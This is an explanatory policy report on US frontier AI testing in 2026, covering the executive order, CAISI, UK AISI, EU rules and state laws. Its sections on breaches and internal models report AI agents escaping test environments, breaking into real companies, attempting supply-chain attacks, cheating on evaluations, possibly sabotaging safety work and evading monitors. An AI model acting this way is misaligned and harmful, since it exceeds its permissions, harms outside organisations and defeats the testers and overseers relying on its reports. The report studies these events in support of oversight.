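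Next, the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" is set by the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order gives no number for the threshold and does not describe it.

Trump's order relies on models' measured ability, which is a better guide to danger than the public computing threshold in Biden's order. But the threshold under Trump's order is secret, so developers cannot work out on their own where it is, and outsiders cannot tell if the NSA changes it. The White House fact sheet describes the benchmark as one against which companies may assess their models, but under the order, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

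The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and strengthen critical infrastructure. Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Project Glasswing, but under the framework the government would help make such choices. A bank that was not chosen might have to defend itself without a tool its competitors already had.

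Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits what agencies can do under this section, but it does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it over a designation it considered wrong.

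### What the 30 days mean

Participation under the order is voluntary, and developers who take part provide access for at most 30 days. The version published by the White House provides for access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so three days of access would fit the wording. People often inaccurately describe the order as a mandatory 30-day review before a model's public release.

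If a developer plans to give a covered model to several banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public in November, government access under the framework would begin no earlier than 2 August. The order requires no particular interval between these partners' access and the public release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) correctly called participation voluntary but counted the month of government access back from the public release. The difference matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, which had partners but no planned public release.

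The order also gives officials no power to extend the period or stop a release. If they were still testing on the thirtieth day, or disagreed with the developer about how to fix a flaw, the developer could apparently release the model anyway. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, noted that a developer who did so might still fear legal and financial consequences.

Companies also had positive reasons to join. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, advice to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions a chance to influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. Developers that don't want government business have less to gain from these benefits, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

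### The draft that Trump withdrew in May

Trump had been due to sign an almost identical order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk also lobbied against the draft. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Other reports said the ceremony was cancelled because the top executives could not attend.

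Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would turn into a compulsory one. The draft already contained the clause against licensing, in the same words as the signed order, so he was objecting to what officials might do later. He had some reason for concern, because Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had publicly compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Wiles reportedly played down the comparison inside the White House. By contrast, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

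The main change from the draft to the signed order was a shorter period of access, cut from up to 90 days to up to 30. The draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* is otherwise so close to the signed order that Pompilio (2026) called them nearly identical in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. One small difference is that the draft told the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order tells them to consult the Secretary of Commerce through that director.

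Jones Walker took the cut as a sign that officials saw the review as harmful to competitiveness rather than as a safeguard. That may be so, but a 90-day period also had practical problems. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, conceded that a company taking part would release its models later than one that did not. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at a time with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. The shorter period makes the workload manageable but leaves less time to discover what each model can do, and too little time had already been a weakness of the 2024 tests.

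### How the order divides the work

Officials had also fought over which part of government should examine the models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that one person called the dispute between Commerce Department officials and national security aides a "knife fight". Lawfare reported that the national cyber director had proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought that intelligence agencies needed early access to the models that were best at hacking, but that Commerce should have a role too.

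The signed order did not create the proposed centre. It did give the NSA much more authority over the new process than NIST.

| Task | Who leads | NIST's role |
|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None named |
| Defend military networks | Secretary of War (Defense) | None named |
| Defend civilian federal networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | None named |
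| Form the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | None named |
| Develop the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Set the threshold for covered models | Director of the NSA | None named |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |

The NSA knows more than any civilian agency about advanced hacking and already handles secret tests, so its role is easy to justify. The Treasury's role is harder to explain, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suspected that it reflected Bessent's influence over AI policy after Mythos rather than any special expertise in the department. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

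Görgen argued that the May draft let civilian officials decide which models it covered and gave the testing to intelligence agencies. The text gives the NSA more power over coverage than he suggested, because the agency's director sets the threshold. Neither version specifies who tests an individual model, so the NSA, CISA or CAISI could do it, or several agencies together. Three days after the order, Trump also directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry through the NSA's AI Security Center to help secure advanced AI and data centres. That work might include joint testing.

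The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with five leading developers. The framework might have clarified CAISI's role. Officials finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but had not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined the new system.

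## June to December 2026: undisclosed tests and the dispute over who should test

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while officials carried out the executive order, and national cyber director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos Preview could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

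*"It feels like early COVID"*, an August CNN report by Gold, described wider restrictions on CAISI. The White House had asked CAISI to delete its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI because it would conflict with the order Trump was planning. Officials then told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and barred its staff from meetings with other agencies.

On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to work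 with CAISI.

### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September, so any ban on all model reports lasted about a month. Officials may have lifted the ban, or it may never have covered Chinese models.

NIST lists no report devoted to an American model after June, but it also lists none between the joint test of o1 in December 2024 and the reported ban. The ban therefore did not end a regular series of reports on American models, though it may have stopped one from starting when the public had particular reason to want it. In the spring, UK AISI had published hacking evaluations of two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Americans who wanted a government's assessment of them had to read the British one.

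### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. This timing made the report more useful than most of CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, which appeared after the weights were public.

The detailed results show what Kimi K3 could not do. ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2, has 41 tasks and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. In the early stages, a model must reach the flawed code and crash the program. It must then read and change the program's memory at will, take control of what the program does, and finally run arbitrary code on the victim's machine.

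According to NIST, Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent therefore came entirely from incomplete attacks, which are much less useful to a criminal. The model may still be able to complete an attack, since a model with an independent 7 per cent chance of doing so on each task would complete none of the 41 about one time in twenty.

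Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated company network. It took over the network in one of ten attempts. Four closed models that were already publicly available had also done so, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

### AI agents that broke into other companies

While officials were designing the new tests, several AI systems caused real harm during existing ones. In July OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). In early August Meta became the third major developer to report a breach, this one by its Muse Spark 1.1 model, according to *Washington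 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

On 28 July, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Its staff had given agents a hacking challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these figures do not show which was more likely to act this way.

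The test's design made the incident possible. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had switched off some safety filters. Both choices help testers measure a model's full ability, but together they give a capable agent the means to cause damage and remove some of the safeguards against it. On 1 October, the institute described changes to its security. Three weeks later, it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install.

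Gold reported that the companies also tightened their testing and that OpenAI planned to halt training for several weeks to make internal changes. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation.

### The framework that companies can see

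On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework required by Trump's order "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went over it with companies the next day. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the companies reviewed a "current draft". The text may therefore have changed after the official called it complete.

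The White House had no plans to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December. The official who announced it did not explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

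Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the August meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these details:

- a covered frontier model is closed, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions;
- the framework excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once they are public;
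- during the 30-day review, secure facilities hold the model, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does;
- officials from several agencies carry out the review;
- officials want models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

A developer could not tell from this definition whether its model qualifies. Under the order, the NSA's director was to set a more exact threshold, based on hacking ability. The classified benchmark may include that threshold, in which case the framework's definition is only a general description. But "national security risks" could also include biological weapons, which the order's benchmark does not cover.

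The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds, because a developer cannot fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The administration may have wanted to avoid burdening American open models while Chinese ones face no review. Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours open models. Huang had been in Washington the week before to see Trump and Lutnick, though no report shows that he asked for the exclusion.

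Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concerns that companies the White House had not briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the terms. Critics quoted by Nolan feared that Washington was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. Officials had not explained how they would choose the "trusted partners" that receive models early, or whether these could include foreign governments.

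### The case for voluntary, classified testing

A good hacking test may contain unpatched software flaws or methods used by a foreign intelligence service. Publishing it would help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers. A company may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if officials promise to keep the results confidential. Some risks are difficult for anyone outside government to measure. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

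The administration is keeping the system voluntary because of concerns about speed and competition with China. Its defenders told Gold that AI changes too fast for a fixed set of rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that a voluntary review could grow into a system of government approval. The voluntary approach has had some success. Five leading developers signed agreements with CAISI although no law required it, and OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

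But OpenAI gave up little by making that repair. Voluntary cooperation is harder to secure when officials find a problem that would delay a valuable product for months. Nobody has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes".

Supporters can reply that the government has other ways to stop a dangerous release. In 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control ban that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because of concerns that users could get around their safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. Both companies objected, and Anthropic argued that the government's actions had no technical basis. The disputes were eventually settled, and the companies released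 the models widely.

This episode counters the criticism that the government is powerless, but it weakens the claim that the system is voluntary, because a developer that declines a review now knows that officials can restrict its model anyway. CAISI published no tests of the models, so outsiders had little basis for deciding whether the department or Anthropic was right.

### The case for compulsory testing

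Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

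The argument is that a company that stops to fix a danger loses ground to rivals that don't, so each may go ahead even if all of them would prefer to wait. A law that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. Testing during training can also find a danger before a company has spent everything needed to finish the model, and before the model can do harm inside the company.

Many people in the industry want the government to do more. More than 1,300 senior staff at major technology companies signed a letter asking the government to create tools for slowing AI development, according to Gold. Paul Christiano, formerly CAISI's senior technical adviser, estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of controlling AI will fail before it becomes broadly superhuman. Joshua Saxe, who was Meta's senior technical expert on AI security until 2026, wanted the government to treat frontier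 models as dangerous materials and set testing standards for them.

In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic already employs people who write risk assessments and work with government testers, while a new competitor would have to hire them. A delay before using a stronger model could also protect whichever company was ahead when the law took effect.

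One reply is to apply the law only to the largest developers, as several state laws do, so that small competitors avoid the cost. This would not help a well-funded newcomer, and officials would still have to decide when training is too risky. The existing tests are a weak basis for that decision, as UK AISI's difficulties in measuring Mythos Preview showed. Officials relying on them would sometimes block safe training or allow dangerous training.

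Supporters of a law would do better to admit this uncertainty and point out that the government is already making such decisions, as the export ban on Anthropic's models showed. Congress could require officials to state their evidence, let the developer respond, and allow an appeal to a court. Gold reported in August that at least two major bipartisan AI bills were moving through Congress, which had not yet passed any general AI law.

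### The case for independent assessors

Under Trump's order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that no technical expert outside this process can catch an error. The plan would add an independent assessment before the final decision, which would stay with government agencies.

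The assessors would come from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities and non-profit organisations run these centres for the government. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies named in the order.

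Liu took the approach from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service before officials authorise its use. Under the plan, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, with advice from the NSA and CISA. A regional power company could then check whether it qualified for early access without knowing anything about the classified benchmark.

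An extra assessor takes time, and the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already have the contracts, people and buildings. That argument is more convincing about money than about time. If the assessor needs ten days to repeat the government's tests, the agencies have at most 20 days for everything else, unless the two work in parallel.

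The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, would designate them. The department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An assessor could still catch a faulty test or a marking mistake, which is the main purpose of the plan. Its findings would be less reassuring to a developer that suspected a political motive, and the public would not see any of the results.

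### The case for public institutes and regulators

UK AISI shows how much a government tester can publish. In 2026 it published hacking evaluations of named American models and a September study in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also gives away its testing software, and it says it released parts of the system behind its evaluations in June. Other researchers can use these tools to repeat a test, and a bank can use the published results to decide how urgently to improve its defences.

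The institute's skill and openness do not give it a right of access, however, and it got no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The July incident also shows that a government tester can cause the kind of harm it is looking for. The institute's defenders can point out that it disclosed the incident, named the models and published its investigation. A classified programme might have kept a similar incident secret, leaving other testers unable to learn from it.

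The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also investigate models that may pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, poses such a risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

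If an evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access for an evaluation.

Opponents of this approach argue that it could make developers release models later in Europe, or not at all, which would leave European defenders without tools that attackers elsewhere might have. However, the large European market gives developers a strong reason to comply. To use its legal power, a regulator also needs expertise, which it could get by hiring specialists or appointing an institute like Britain's. The act does not settle how much the public will learn, because officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

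The table compares the proposals with the two European models.

| System | Can a developer refuse a test? | Who sees the results | Models kept inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Yes | Officials, and developers where officials think it appropriate | Only if the developer offers them |
| Amodei's proposal | No | Depends on the law | Covered |
| Federation of American Scientists | Yes, as under the order | Assessors and officials | As under the order |
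| UK AISI | Yes | The public, in part | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | No, if the model is on the EU market | The Commission | Mostly not covered |

### How much has to be secret?

Protecting a test's contents does not justify hiding everything about it. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro used an unpublished programming benchmark but explained the scoring method, the margin of error and the choice of comparison models. The government could describe its hacking tests in the same way and keep the tasks classified. Publishing most of what the August framework reportedly contains, such as rules on access logs and confidentiality, would give an attacker little help.

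Outside checking matters because hacking tests often go wrong. In July UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and CAISI had found similar problems in its tests the year before. The classified benchmark probably has the same weakness. If agents passed it by exploiting a loophole, the NSA might classify a harmless model as dangerous. If a marking program rejected valid exploits, a dangerous model might escape review. Assessors with security clearances could find such mistakes, so the Federation of American Scientists' plan would help even if the government published nothing.

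Publication also protects against political interference, which cleared assessors may not be able to expose. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. UK AISI is also under political control, since it is part of a government ministry. But if ministers pressed it to soften a finding, outsiders could compare its published results with those of other testers. They can't do this for an American evaluation that only the government and the developer have seen.

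### What CAISI can afford

Estimates of CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million, depending on whether they include a federal loan. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also counts about half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as its British counterpart, according to Gold.

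IFP estimated in a May report that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A minimal version would cost $26 million and could run basic evaluations and write basic standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, in a request it prepared before the release of Mythos Preview.

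The larger estimate consists of these parts:

| Purpose | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Computing, contractors, support staff and other costs | About $32 million |

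IFP based the staff costs on a salary of about $195,000, or roughly $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, the first four items, $52 million in all, would pay for about 150 people if spent entirely on staff. IFP consulted evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at UK AISI. But it applied the same salary to everyone, which it acknowledged was too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

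IFP's allowance for computing, 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs or a little under $6 million, may be too small. UK AISI found in 2026 that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a tester on a tight budget may underestimate what a model can do. The cost also rises as models become able to work on longer tasks.

The shortage affects each proposal differently. An expanded role for the NSA, or for the research centres in Liu's plan, would use staff and facilities the government already pays for. But some officials told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff for the work, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it. Compulsory testing would need the most new money, because officials could not skip a model when they were busy. Even $84 million is small beside what the leading developers spend. A power to block training would be hard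 to justify if the government had too few people to examine the evidence.

### Models that never leave the company

Trump's order counts the 30 days back from a model's planned release to trusted partners. If a developer keeps a model for its own use, the period never begins. The developer could still offer the model for testing, but at the August meetings officials asked for models that were close to public release.

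Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July breaches support this view, because developers were still testing the agents when they reached other companies' systems.

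A developer can also use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. If that model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to sabotage safety work, the fault could affect every later model before a government tester sees any of them. Customers and outside researchers often find faults in public models, but they can't check unreleased ones.

The EU's law offers only limited help. It applies mainly to models on the European market, and it largely exempts research before release and models that a company uses only internally. UK AISI has studied part of the problem by agreement with developers. Its staff attack the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, to find out whether a misbehaving agent could escape notice.

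Amodei's proposed waiting period deals with internal use most directly, since it would start before developers used a much stronger model to help build its successor. To enforce it, the government would have to know that the model existed. Biden's order, since rescinded, had required developers to report large training runs whether or not they planned a release. Trump's order lets developers decide whether to tell the government about a model they don't plan to release.

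## How federal standards have changed what companies do

NIST cannot compel private developers to follow its guidance, so the guidance changes what a company does only when someone gives the company a reason to follow it, such as a government department choosing a supplier, a state legislature, a court, an insurer or the public. Several of these pressures have worked for years in cybersecurity, but for frontier AI most of them date from 2026. The leading AI companies had also adopted many of the recommended practices before NIST wrote them down.

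### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known AI text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the agency to write it. NIST intended it for organisations of any size in any sector.

The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation decides who is responsible for the risks and what its policies are. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers choosing which to deal with first and acting on them. A hospital that wants software to flag urgent X-rays might put a named doctor in charge, list the ways the software could miss a fracture, test it on old scans, and decide when staff must stop using it.

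The framework does not set a maximum error rate or forbid any use, so two hospitals could follow it faithfully, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about buying the software. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt but makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether an organisation has followed it.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comments. The announcement's picture shows the same four functions, so organisations that built their procedures around them may not have to start again. The AI Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to misinformation and other subjects. If the final version omits misinformation, a company that wants a recognised method for handling that risk will have to look elsewhere.

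### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, on President Obama's orders. The framework grouped security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and let each company set its own targets. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. His order did not bind private companies, but it gave the agencies' suppliers a reason to learn the framework's terms.

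The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 per cent of American organisations were using the framework in 2015, and forecast 50 per cent by 2020. The 2015 figure predates Trump's order by two years, so it shows that a voluntary text can spread without a government mandate. Neither figure shows how thoroughly the organisations used the framework, what they would have done without it, or whether they suffered fewer break-ins. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2020 that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no way to determine how far companies in their sectors had adopted it.

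The framework has also shaped later guidance. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices for AI incidents, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices refer throughout to specific controls in the framework's second version, so a security team that already uses the Cybersecurity Framework can add AI incidents to its existing procedures.

NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which extends the framework to AI. The consultancy KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use the profile as a benchmark to judge whether a company has been diligent about security.

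The Cybersecurity Framework is an imperfect precedent for frontier testing. It gave thousands of ordinary companies an organised version of what security experts already knew, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they employ many of the field's experts. NIST therefore has less to teach them, although it can still give them a common method and help their customers ask better questions.

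### Federal purchasing

A government can make following its guidance a condition of selling to it, without regulating companies. CAISI's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) on testing models for the USAi platform is an early step toward such a condition.

Under the agreement, CAISI supplies testing tools and helps GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and test models on real government work. According to GSA, the two agencies will also write guidelines and checklists that other departments can use. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the work includes assessing models before an agency deploys them and measuring their performance afterwards.

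For example, a department could add a question to its checklist about how often an agent obeys planted instructions over 25 attempts. A vendor that had measured only single attempts would then run the longer test, and might find and repair a weakness. Private customers would benefit too, because the vendor sells much the same model to everyone.

Neither agency has announced a pass mark, however, or a requirement that vendors follow NIST's guidance. The agreement may improve the government's tests, but those tests predate it. GSA's platform launched with an evaluation suite, which GSA promoted as a way for employees to explore models before deciding what to buy.

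The Defense Department has a stronger purchasing rule. Since the end of 2017, it has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a NIST list of security requirements. NIST can't punish a contractor for ignoring the list, but the Justice Department can pursue one that misrepresents its compliance to get paid.

In March 2025 one such contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims of this kind. It had given the Defense Department a compliance score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later told the company that its true score was −142, and according to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the figure for almost a year. The NIST text had serious financial consequences because a contract referred to it and another department enforced the contract. There is nothing comparable in the announcements about USAi.

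In spring 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to create a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the order as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can set expectations across a market.

### The wording of the state laws

California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, refers to standards without naming NIST. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

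The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same list, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating those standards. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

These clauses are weaker than some summaries suggest. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the duty as documenting a developer's "alignment" with national and international standards, but the wording requires only an account of the developer's approach, which could apparently include explaining why it rejected a NIST recommendation. New York's act does not define "national standards" either, so a lawyer could argue that an unfinished NIST draft, or a guideline that never went through a standards body, does not count.

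The laws have more force once a developer has made a promise. In New York, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For example, NIST's guidance might lead a developer to write in its framework that it will repeat every hacking test ten times and report a margin of error. The developer doesn't have to include this promise, but once it publishes it, it can be fined for running a test only once.

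New York's incident-reporting rules can give federal standards legal force more directly. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours. The office may designate a federal "guidance document" as an alternative if its reporting terms are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it is meant to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to comply by meeting the federal terms violates state law if it falls short, even though the federal document itself is voluntary.

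The October 2026 practices include notifying the government of incidents, so they are an obvious candidate for New York to designate. The state could do so only if their terms were as demanding as its own deadline. California has a similar mechanism.

National standards may also affect which companies California's law covers. Starting in 2027, the California Legislature expects the state's technology department to advise it on redefining the law's scope in light of new standards and research. A better federal method of identifying dangerous models could help replace the law's computing threshold.

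Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could increase demand for exact standards, because auditors who have only a company's own promises to check against can establish whether the company kept them but not whether they were sufficient.

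### State rules and a national policy

SB 53, a state law, in effect sets a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

The Trump administration wants to remove many such laws. A December 2025 order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the administration's later policy framework calls for overriding state laws that regulate AI development. The California and New York laws could be prime targets, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT.

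"National standard" here means a single set of legal rules for the whole country, while in the state laws "national standards" are technical documents that a developer might follow. If the administration succeeded without putting duties like those in the state laws into a federal law, NIST's guidance would lose one of the few mechanisms that can make it binding on a frontier developer.

### The defence in Texas law

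Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rewards companies for using NIST's guidance. The act bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group.

A company can avoid liability under the act if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework. Substantial compliance with another nationally or internationally recognised framework also meets the second condition. Many of the act's bans cover only intentional conduct, so a careful developer may seldom need the defence.

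Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version", a federal agency can change the conditions of a defence under state law without a vote in the state legislature. The law also refers to other recognised frameworks, which should limit the confusion if NIST renames or replaces the profile along with the main text.

Ohio passed a similar law for cybersecurity in 2018. A business that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. This is probably a stronger incentive than the Texas one, because breaches are common and a company can suffer one without intending any harm. But companies don't have to explain why they adopt a framework, so it is hard to say how many did so because of either law.

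### Courts, insurers and bank examiners

A court may consider a standard even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the claimant must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If a hijacked AI agent emptied a customer's bank account, the customer's lawyer could point to NIST's advice on limiting what agents can do and ask why the company had not followed it.

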